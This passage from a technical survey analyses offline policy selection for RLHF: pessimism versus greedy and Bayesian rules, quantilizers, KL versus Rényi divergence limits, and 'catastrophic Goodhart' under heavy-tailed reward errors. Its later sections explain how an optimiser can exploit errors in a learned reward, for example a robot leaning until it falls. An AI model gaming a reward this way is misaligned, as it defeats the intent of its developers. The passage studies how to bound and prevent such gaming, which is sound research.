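$$c\,\max_{m}\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\log m)}{n_m}}$$

for some constant $c$. Setting $m = 1$ shows that it is at least $c/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-sampled arm. The second theorem says that every rule in the family has a worst-case regret of at most $12\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, for a $\delta$ that depends on the counts. All the rules are therefore minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

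The upper bound follows from how far each index can be from its true mean. When the intervals are valid, each average is within $\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the true mean. The adjustment moves the index by at most the same amount, so each index is within $2\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of its true mean. Choosing the highest index then loses at most $4\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, and the chance of invalid intervals adds at most $\delta$.

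The rules tie because the least-sampled arm determines the worst case, and that arm might be good or bad. Suppose one arm is known to be worth 0.5. The other is worth either 1 or 0 and has been observed once, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The pessimistic rule subtracts two standard errors and the optimistic rule adds two.

| Rule | Expected regret if the uncertain arm is worth 1 | Expected regret if it is worth 0 |
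|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.467 | 0.003 |
| Greedy | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Optimistic | 0.003 | 0.467 |

The greedy rule has the smallest worst case, about a third of the others'. The three rules still tie under the theorems, which ignore constant and logarithmic factors. If every arm has the same number of observations, the adjustment is the same for all arms, so the three rules make identical choices.

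### Which rule wins on which problems

Two rules with similar worst-case regret can perform very differently on a particular problem, so Xiao and colleagues ask whether any rule is close to the best on every problem. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret of any rule that is minimax optimal up to a fixed factor. They prove that for any rule there are problems on which its regret exceeds this benchmark by a factor that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, so no rule stays within a constant factor of the benchmark on every problem.

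The proof uses two mirror-image problems, each with two arms. A rule that gives the first arm a small head start does extremely well when that arm is better, and a rule that favours the second arm does equally well in the other problem, but no single rule can match both. In at least one of the problems, any single rule therefore has vastly more regret than the rule that favours the better arm, though both regrets can be negligible. With 100 observations of each arm, the proof's two arms are worth 1 and 0, and the greedy rule picks the worse one less than once in a trillion times. A rule that gives the better arm a head start of 0.2 errs about 70,000 times less often. Because both error rates are so small, this theorem alone gives a developer little reason to worry about using any particular rule.

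The differences matter more when the counts are uneven. According to Xiao and colleagues' bounds, pessimism does well if the data include many observations of some good arm. Optimism does well if the data cover all the arms worse than some good arm, since an arm with little data is then likely to be good. The greedy bound requires plenty of data on both a good arm and all the arms worse than it.

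Their simulations with 100 arms agree with this. Pessimism did best when 30% of the observations came from the best arm, or from the tenth-best, and the other arms shared the rest equally. Optimism did best when the best arm, or the ten best, had very few observations.

A pessimistic rule can also keep repeating a mistake after deployment. In a proof in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), one arm has a constant value, and the other has $m$ initial observations and is better by one standard error, $1/\sqrt{m}$. With probability 16%, the average of those observations is below the constant arm's value. The pessimistic rule then picks the constant arm in every round, so it never collects the data that could correct its estimate of the better arm. If $m = 25$, the loss is 0.2 per round.

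Xiao and colleagues nevertheless argue that pessimism wins on most problems when there are many arms. They suppose that $m$ of the $k$ arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and each of the others has one observation. The pessimistic rule's regret bound is then lower than the optimistic rule's with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This figure is 50% for two arms with one well sampled, and 99.6% for ten arms with five well sampled. The same result holds against the greedy rule. Pessimism loses its advantage only if the well-sampled arms are exactly the $m$ worst. With five of ten arms chosen at random, the best well-sampled arm has an average rank of about 1.8, so a rule that chooses only well-sampled arms gives up little.

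The result compares upper bounds on regret, but in simulations that measured actual regret, pessimism was also the best of the three rules on a growing share of problems as the number of arms increased. The more important assumption is that an arm's quality doesn't affect how much data it has. If a competent policy collected the data, good arms probably have more data than bad ones, which favours pessimism further. If a poor policy collected it, or some good arms are new, the arms with the most data may well be the worst.

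### A criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also find a measure that distinguishes the rules. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when it is known which arm is best. That difficulty is within a constant factor of $1/\sqrt{n_*}$, where $n_*$ is the number of observations of the best arm. For the pessimistic rule, the ratio never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of observations.

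For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio can grow without limit, even after dividing by $\sqrt{\log n}$. Suppose there are two arms, the best arm's value is 0.1 higher than the other's, and the other arm has been observed once. The greedy rule picks the worse arm at least 46% of the time, however many observations the best arm has. Its regret therefore stays above 0.046, while the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value falls towards zero as that arm is observed more.

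The criterion gives little weight to regret in cases where pessimism does badly. If the best arm has one observation and the other has a million, the pessimistic rule will probably pick the wrong arm, but its regret is divided by a large number. Xiao and colleagues' bound for the optimistic rule implies that its regret is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where arm $j$ is the least-sampled of the worse arms. A criterion that divided regret by that quantity would favour optimism, because the optimistic rule would be near-optimal and the pessimistic rule's ratio could grow without limit. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as a characterisation of pessimism. It gives a developer a reason to be pessimistic only if the best option is likely to be well sampled.

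### How both results can be true

Zhu and colleagues include only problems in which the data cover the best policy, while Xiao and colleagues fix the amount of data on each arm and allow any arm to be the best. Reversing the sign of the first weight in the four-option problem shows how much this difference matters. The true rewards become 1.1, 1.0, 0 and 0.1, so option 1 is the best, but the developer makes the same comparisons. For large $n$ and a 95% confidence set, the expected regrets are as follows.

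| Problem | Greedy | Pessimistic, relative to option 3 | Pessimistic, relative to option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (option 4 is best) | 0.27 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reversed (option 1 is best) | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0 |

Relative to option 3, the data cover the best option in the original problem but not in the reversed one. The class Zhu and colleagues study therefore includes only the original problem, and within that class pessimism does better than the greedy policy. Xiao and colleagues' approach would include both problems, and the greedy policy would then have the smallest worst case.

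Pessimism gets its advantage from the coverage assumption, which a developer cannot confirm from the comparisons. The original and reversed problems differ only in which option is more likely to win the single comparison between options 2 and 3. If option 3 wins, that is some evidence for the original problem, but not enough to rule out the reversed one.

A third approach averages regret over problems drawn from a prior. In that setting, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that the greedy policy does better than the pessimistic one.

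### When the objective includes a KL penalty

More recent work studies the KL-penalised objective that developers use in RLHF. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that under this objective the greedy policy can reach a regret of $\epsilon$ without pessimism, using a number of comparisons that grows only as $1/\epsilon$. The usual theorems without a penalty give $1/\epsilon^2$. Regret here is the shortfall in $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

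With the penalty, data that cover the reference policy also cover every policy that could be optimal. For any reward function $f$ with values between 0 and 1, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta f(y)}$, so its probability for any response is between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times the reference policy's. In the four-option problem, the data never include option 4, so they do not cover a reference policy that ever picks it.

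The cost is a factor that grows exponentially with $\eta$. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the theorem requires

$$\frac{6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, C_{\mathrm{ref}}\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy. With 1,000 candidates, perfect coverage ($C_{\mathrm{ref}} = 1$), 95% confidence and a target of 0.1, this is about 12,000 comparisons for $\eta = 1$ and about 8 trillion for $\eta = 10$.

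Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a pessimistic rule for the same objective, using observed rewards instead of comparisons. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses and $n$ observations, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\eta\,SAC^*}{n} \;\text{ for a strong penalty, and }\; \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}} \;\text{ for a weak one,}$$

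apart from logarithmic factors. Here $C^*$ is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both cases, so the pessimistic rule is close to minimax optimal however strong the penalty is.

The pessimistic bound depends on $C^*$, while the greedy bound has an exponential factor. Since $C^*$ can itself be as large as $e^\eta$, the pessimistic bound is much better only when the reference policy covers the best policy well. Both are again upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't establish whether the greedy policy really needs so much data.

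A small example shows that it sometimes does. Let $\eta = 20$, and suppose a prompt has a common response with a true reward of 0.5 and a rare one with a true reward of 0.25. The reference policy gives the rare response with probability $e^{-\eta/2}$, or about once in 22,000 draws. People rate 22,000 draws, each with a 0 or a 1. The rare response has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and if it does, a 25% chance of being rated 1. If both happen, the greedy policy gives the rare response about half the time, and its penalised regret is about 0.34. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.03.

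If $\eta$ increases and the number of ratings grows as $e^{\eta/2}$, the greedy policy's expected regret stays at about 0.03 or more. The pessimistic policy's regret falls towards zero, because the common response has thousands of ratings and a single rating is never enough to make the policy favour the rare one. If the rare response were better, the same pessimism would keep the policy from using it.

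## The Bayesian case for maximising expected reward

In the examples where the plug-in maximiser did worst, it relied on an estimate based on a single observation. A Bayesian developer would combine that observation with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the resulting posterior. If the prior is right, no other rule for choosing a policy from the data, pessimistic or not, gives a higher true return on average.

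### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the true reward is a random draw from a prior that the developer knows, and the developer also knows how the data $D$ depend on it. The posterior mean reward is $\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y) \mid D]$. Let $\pi_B$ be the policy with the highest average $\bar r$, and let $\pi_D$ be the policy that any other rule picks from the same data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J^*(\pi_B)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J^*(\pi_D)\big],$$

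where the average is over true rewards from the prior and over the data that each would produce.

The proof starts with a fixed data set $D$. A policy's return is an average of rewards, so its expected return given $D$ is the same average of posterior mean rewards, $\mathbb{E}[J^*(\pi) \mid D] = J_{\bar r}(\pi)$. By definition, $\pi_B$ maximises $J_{\bar r}$, so no policy has a higher expected return given $D$. This is true for every data set, so it is also true on average over data sets. Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return, and the best possible return doesn't depend on the policy, so $\pi_B$ also has the lowest expected regret.

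This is the same inequality that makes a conservative policy best on its own risk measure, except that the measure here is posterior expected return. It applies to true return only because we assume that true rewards follow the prior. If one fixed function $g$ replaces $r^*$, the conclusion can be false, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that $\pi_B$ does best under any particular true reward.

When transition probabilities are unknown, return is not linear in them, so the developer has to average each policy's return over the possible models instead of planning in an average model. The best policy may also adapt to what it observes after deployment.

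### Shrinkage instead of caution

The correction that Smith and Winkler proposed in 2006 for the optimizer's curse follows from the same premise. Let $I$ be the option with the highest posterior mean. Since $I$ depends only on the data,

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r_I - r^*_I] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r_I - r^*_I \mid D]\,\big] = 0.$$

On average, the chosen policy earns exactly the reward the developer expects, even though the developer picked the policy with the highest of many estimates and subtracted no penalty for uncertainty.

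With normal distributions the calculation is short. If an option's true value has prior mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and its estimate has standard error $s$, then

$$\text{posterior mean} = w \times \text{estimate} + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

A noisier estimate shrinks more towards the prior mean. In the running example, suppose that the margins are 95% intervals and that policies of this kind have returns with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

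| Policy | Estimate | Standard error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.026 | 0.94 | 0.594 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.153 | 0.30 | 0.560 |

B has the highest posterior mean, although C had the highest estimate. The Bayesian maximiser, which has no aversion to risk, therefore chooses B, as the pessimistic rule did.

The two rules differ in other cases. Suppose a fourth policy has an estimate of 0.30 ± 0.30. Pessimism scores it at 0, while shrinkage raises it to 0.44, because a poor result from so little data is probably too low. The Bayesian choice also depends on the prior. If the prior standard deviation were above 0.15, or if new policies typically returned 0.56 instead of 0.50, C would rank above B.

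When every estimate is equally precise and every option has the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change how the options rank. The plug-in maximiser then makes the Bayes-optimal choice, and its only error is overestimating the return.

### The theorem for logged data

Imad Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proves the theorem for contextual bandits, where a system sees a context such as a user's history, takes one action and receives a reward. The data are a log of past contexts, actions and rewards. An earlier paper on the same method, *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024), contains the same proof. Both show that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest posterior mean reward, minimises expected regret, which they call "Bayes suboptimality".

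They also bound the size of that regret. Jin and colleagues' three-part split of regret applies here too, with posterior means as the scores. The optimisation error is never positive and, by the argument above, the spurious correlation averages zero without any penalty. The remaining term is the amount by which the developer underestimates the best action, which is small if the posterior is precise about that action, even if it is imprecise about the others.

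The 2024 version of the bound should depend on the number of actions but doesn't. Suppose 100 actions have independent standard normal values and the data are too noisy to help. The greedy policy's expected regret is about 2.5, but the 2024 paper's bound can be as low as 1.5. Its proof treats the identity of the best action as unrelated to the error in that action's estimate. Aouali's thesis has a corrected bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

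The thesis also compares greedy and pessimistic versions of its method in simulation, on problems with 100 or 1,000 actions and contexts described by ten numbers. The greedy version performed better on average, which was to be expected because the simulated problems were drawn from the prior that the method assumed. The pessimistic version was also extremely cautious, since with ten features and 95% confidence its formula subtracts 5.2 posterior standard deviations from each estimate.

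The 2024 paper attributes the preference for greedy policies to its choice of metric. It contrasts this metric with the approach of Hong and colleagues (2023), who fix the data, let only the reward vary, and use pessimism. But fixing the data doesn't change which policy minimises expected regret, because the proof works for each data set separately. With fixed data, pessimism can have an advantage only if the developer judges regret by something other than its average, such as a limit that it stays below with 95% probability.

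### What conservative theorems can still prove

If a theorem shows that a pessimistic policy has a higher expected return than a maximiser, the maximiser must therefore be using something other than the correct posterior mean. Either it treats a raw estimate as exact, or it has the wrong beliefs. Any other theorem showing that a conservative policy is better has to use a different criterion, such as the worst case, the chance of falling below a baseline, or performance under one fixed true reward.

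The KL-penalised example with a rare response belongs to the first group. The greedy policy went wrong there by taking a single rating of 1 at face value. With a uniform prior on the average rating, the posterior mean after that rating is 2/3. The policy that maximises the same penalised objective then gives the rare response about 0.1% of the time instead of half the time. (The theorem covers this objective as well, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the true reward.)

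The four-option problem shows how a prior can produce the same behaviour as pessimism. Suppose the developer assigns probability $p$ to the original version, in which option 4 is best, and $1-p$ to the reversed version, in which option 1 is best. If $p$ is between 27% and 73%, the Bayes-optimal policy follows the single comparison between options 2 and 3 and has an expected regret of 0.27, the same as the greedy policy. If $p$ is above 73%, the Bayes-optimal policy always picks option 4 regardless of the comparison, as pessimism relative to option 3 does. Its expected regret is then $1-p$.

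So pessimism is Bayes-optimal in this problem for a developer who was already fairly confident that the data covered the best option. More generally, a developer who maximises a lower limit makes the same choices as a Bayesian who is certain that every policy is worth exactly its lower limit. Hardly anyone believes this, but the choices can still be good when poorly covered options tend to be bad.

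### Learning after deployment

The Bayesian approach also has an advantage when the system can observe rewards after deployment. In the two-armed bandit of Ni and colleagues, a heavily penalised agent always plays the arm that the data cover, which pays out half the time. Their Bayesian agent, which has no penalty, tries the unseen arm briefly and then settles on whichever arm looks better. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the penalised one when the unseen arm was worse and much more when it was better.

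Suppose an agent follows a simple version of this strategy for 100 rounds, and every payout rate for the unseen arm is equally likely. The agent tries that arm ten times and keeps it only if it pays out at least six times. It collects 60.2 payouts on average, compared with 50 for an agent that never leaves the known arm. The average is about 79 if the unseen arm's rate is 0.8 and about 47 if it is 0.2.

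The gain comes entirely from feedback. If there is only one round, both arms have an expected payout of 0.5, and the Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer either. A language model that never observes the true reward of its responses couldn't use this strategy, although its developers could collect new ratings and retrain it.

In another theorem by Ni and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal policy outperforms the worst-case-optimal one on the true task when the data are skewed like the bandit's. The margin depends on two coverage ratios, one for each approach. The ratio for the worst-case policy can grow without limit, while averaging over the posterior keeps the Bayesian one bounded. The margin can't hold for every true task with such data, because in their experiment the conservative agent does better whenever the unseen arm is worse.

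The practical algorithm, NEUBAY, represents the posterior by an ensemble of learned environment models and trains a policy with memory on simulated runs. On 33 data sets from two standard collections of control tasks, it performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. These results show that good performance doesn't require explicit penalties, but not that Bayesian maximisation is better in general.

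NEUBAY also had to address a problem that would not arise with an exact posterior. Training estimates an action's value from the rewards over the simulated steps plus the agent's own estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. Ni and colleagues reduce the influence of that final estimate by simulating further ahead, usually 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 99% after one step, 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. Shorter simulations failed because of severe overestimation. The algorithm still uses uncertainty to end a simulated run when the models' predictions differ too much, but it doesn't subtract that uncertainty from the reward.

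### When the posterior is only approximate

The usual reply to the theorem is that nobody has the correct posterior, so a penalty might compensate for errors in the approximation. Guo (2026) tests this in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* by applying two rules to the same fitted posterior. (A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which here give the long-run value of each action in each situation.) One rule takes the action with the highest posterior mean, and the other subtracts 0.75 posterior standard deviations from each action's mean before taking the highest.

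The simulated task has four actions, one of which makes up only 3% of the data. Over 30 repetitions, the penalty raised the average true value of the chosen action at every sample size. With 30 observations per task, it reduced the average shortfall relative to the best action from 0.118 to 0.065. The rule without a penalty chose the rare action 49% of the time, compared with 23% for the penalised rule. With 170 observations, the penalty raised the average value by 0.004, and both rules chose the rare action at most 2% of the time.

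The likely explanation is that the prior was too optimistic. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero for every action, but the true value averages about −0.45 for the rare action and about −0.25 for the others. The common actions have enough data to correct the prior. For the rare action, in situations far from any data, the posterior mean stays near 0 and the standard deviation near 0.5. The penalty lowers the rare action's score to about −0.375, which is close to its true average.

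In this task, then, the penalty did much of the work that a better prior would have done. It also helped because the rare action was usually the worst of the four. If the rare action had been the best, the same penalty would have steered the policy away from it. The experiment supports using a penalty when the prior is doubtful and the data probably contain few examples of bad options. It doesn't contradict the theorem, whose premise was false here. (Both rules also used value estimates from training that already included a penalty, so the comparison covers only the final choice of action.)

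An imperfect prior can still be useful. Aouali's thesis added errors of increasing size to the prior's means and variances. Performance fell, more from errors in the means than from errors in the variances. The method still beat its closest competitor, a Bayesian method that did not share information between actions. The comparison included no pessimistic method, and the thesis leaves open what guarantees hold under a wrong prior.

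### Caution as a preference

A developer can also be cautious without doubting the posterior. Under Bayesian decision theory, the best policy maximises expected utility, which need not be proportional to return. If utility is concave in return, so each further gain matters less than the one before, a sure return is better than a gamble with the same mean.

For example, let the utility of a return $J$ be $-e^{-kJ}$, where a larger $k$ means more aversion to risk. If the posterior is normal, maximising expected utility is equivalent to maximising

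$$\text{posterior mean} - \tfrac{k}{2} \times \text{posterior variance}.$$

In the running example with a prior standard deviation of 0.20, C's posterior mean is 0.626 and B's is 0.598, so a developer who cares only about expected return chooses C. C's variance is larger by 0.014, so a developer with $k$ above about 3.9 chooses B.

Whether a concave utility is appropriate depends on what the reward measures. If $r^*$ already reflects how people would choose between gambles, applying a concave function to it counts their aversion to risk twice. This problem doesn't arise if $r^*$ measures something like money or user ratings. People may also care about the total effect of a deployment. If they do, a concave utility over the total gives a reason to be cautious about uncertain rewards in particular, because errors in the learned reward don't average out over many conversations as chance variation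 does.

This justifies some caution, but not every pessimistic rule. The theorem still holds when expected utility replaces expected return, so a policy that maximises a lower confidence limit can at best match the expected utility of a policy that maximises expected utility directly.

### Rejecting the expectation criterion

A more radical reply is that a developer shouldn't have to express ignorance as a single probability distribution. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example (1961), an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. No probabilities are consistent with both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

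Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give axioms that allow this pattern. Standard theory requires that a preference between two gambles survive when both are mixed with the same third gamble. They require this only when the third is a sure outcome, and they add an axiom in favour of hedging. Anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms acts as if maximising

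$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]$$

for some set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions, with utility here equal to return. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution over a confidence set of rewards, this is the pessimistic rule.

The axioms give pessimism a coherent rationale, but they don't imply that it leads to higher true returns. They also don't determine which distributions a developer should include in the set. The set represents the decision-maker's preferences, and the axioms don't imply that it is a 95% confidence set computed from human comparisons.

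Someone who follows the rule can also reverse their own earlier plan. Suppose a person bets on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If they update each distribution in the set, the chance of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1. The worst case is better for red, so they would switch. The original bet still wins if the ball is yellow, so planning to switch amounts to betting on "red or yellow" from the start, which has a guaranteed chance of winning of only 1/3. A Bayesian with a single prior never reverses a plan in this way.

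## Bounds from staying near a trusted policy or deferring to a mentor

The guarantees so far depend on an assumption about the true reward, whether a prior, an error model or a valid confidence set. A developer who can't defend any of these may still have a trusted source of behaviour, such as the deployed model or a human expert. Some theorems limit how much more often a new policy may give any response than the trusted policy does. Others cover agents that can hand control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations.

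### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed to avoid a maximiser's extreme choices. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's responses by learned reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted policy, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a plug-in maximiser over the responses that the trusted policy could give.

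Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the trusted policy and $\pi_q$ the quantilizer. Each response in the top fraction has its probability multiplied by $1/q$ (or less, if it lies on the boundary), and every other response gets zero. So $\pi_q(y) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/q$ for every response. Let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(y)$ and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,c(y) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c].$$

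The proof uses nothing about the learned reward, and the developer doesn't have to know what the cost is.

Suppose the trusted policy gives a seriously harmful response once in a million conversations, on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then does so at most 100 times in a million. The rate gets that high only if every harmful response is in the top 1% by learned reward. If harm is unrelated to learned reward, the rate stays at one in a million. If the trusted policy is harmful 1% of the time, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

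The inequality holds for every cost function, so it contains no information about which responses are harmful. By the replacement test, all of that information comes from the premise that the trusted policy rarely causes harm. The inequality also doesn't show that a quantilizer causes less harm than a maximiser. If the response with the highest learned reward is harmless but some others in the top 1% are harmful, the maximiser causes no harm and the quantilizer causes some.

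Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher average learned reward than a quantilizer. If a policy $\pi$ satisfies the cost bound for every possible cost, then applying the bound to a cost of 1 for a single response $y$ and 0 for all others shows that $\pi(y) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/q$. A policy maximises learned reward under this cap by giving the highest-ranked responses as much probability as the cap allows until none is left, which is what a quantilizer does. Another policy with the same guarantee may well have a higher true return.

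Best-of-$N$ satisfies the same bound with $q = 1/N$, because it can return a response only if it is among the $N$ drafts, which has probability at most $N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. When there are many possible responses and no ties, the best of 100 drafts ranks on average at the 99.0th percentile of learned reward, while the quantilizer with the same cap averages the 99.5th.

### From a harm bound to a floor on return

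The cost can also be the amount by which the learned reward overestimates the true one. Let $k$ be the average overestimate on the trusted policy's responses, with underestimates counted as zero. Then

$$J^*(\pi_q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\hat r] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If $k = 0.001$, $q = 0.01$ and the quantilizer's average learned reward is 0.70, its true return is at least 0.60. This bound requires some knowledge of the reward, but only one average over ordinary behaviour, which the developer could estimate by having people rate a sample of the trusted policy's responses.

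Counting underestimates as zero matters because hidden benefits could otherwise mask hidden harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows this masking by assuming only that the part of the true reward missing from the agent's objective averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations. Suppose 99% of demonstrated actions are better than they look by 1 and 1% are worse than they look by 99. The average hidden reward is zero, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might choose only from the harmful 1%. MIRI likewise lists ordinary actions with very good or very bad results among the cases that quantilizers handle poorly.

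Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when the hidden reward has an upper limit. If the reward has neither an upper nor a lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, because that limit caps a maximiser's losses.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks by true reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The bound permits this because it limits the loss relative to the trusted policy but doesn't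 guarantee improvement over it.

The cap also weakens when a system makes many decisions. If a policy quantilizes each of 20 successive choices with $q = 0.5$, it can make a particular sequence of choices $2^{20}$ times as likely, or about a million times. A harmful sequence that the trusted policy produced once in a million runs could become almost certain. Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the cap at $1/q$, but the developer has to rank complete sequences. Quantilizing each choice also keeps the total harm to at most $1/q$ times the trusted policy's if each choice contributes its own harm, independently of the others.

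### Why a KL budget is weaker than a ratio cap

Developers of language models usually limit KL divergence instead of the largest ratio. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's responses, so a response that has become a million times as likely counts as only 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in that average.

Suppose an event has probability $p$ under the trusted policy and $p'$ under the new one. The KL divergence is then at least

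$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p},$$

and a policy that changes nothing except how often the event occurs has exactly this divergence. For $p$ equal to one in a million and $p' = 0.76$, the first term is about 10.3 and the second about −0.3. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows a one-in-a-million event to happen 76% of the time.

Between the KL budget and the ratio cap lies a family of measures called Rényi divergences,

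$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage measure used in the regret bounds, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a largest ratio of 100, so its divergence is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, at every order. The same limit on the divergence allows very different amounts of harm depending on the order.

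| Quantity limited to 4.6 nats | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.01% |

To guarantee the quantilizer's limit of one in ten thousand with a KL constraint alone, a developer would have to cap the KL divergence at about 0.00036 nats, which leaves almost no room to improve the policy.

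### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The calculation above concerns what a KL budget permits, but whether optimisation would use the budget that way depends on how large the errors in the learned reward can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies learned rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. It proves that if such a reward also has a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

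The construction raises the probability of very high scores by a small amount. If the score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Scores above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ responses. A policy that gives those once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the true return hardly changes, since 99,999 of every 100,000 responses come from the same distribution as before.

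If the true reward has light tails and the KL divergence approaches zero, the true return cannot end up higher than the reference policy's, even while the learned reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true return grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta} = e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{(\hat r-r^*)/\beta}$. Because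 the errors are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, while the first shifts it upwards.

Independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, true rewards are standard normal. The errors are normal with variance 4 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet selecting for an ever higher learned reward picks out responses in the middle range, where large errors are possible, so the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0.)

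The open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. A search for token sequences with very high scores found none that would raise the average score without a large KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and the theorem can only hold approximately.

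*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a stricter divergence, Rényi divergence of any order above 1, also limits the rise in average learned reward. The theorem covers tails that shrink like $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, which includes many heavy tails but not the $1/t^3$ example. A ratio cap covers that example too, because the average size of the error under the new policy is at most $1/q$ times its average under the trusted one.

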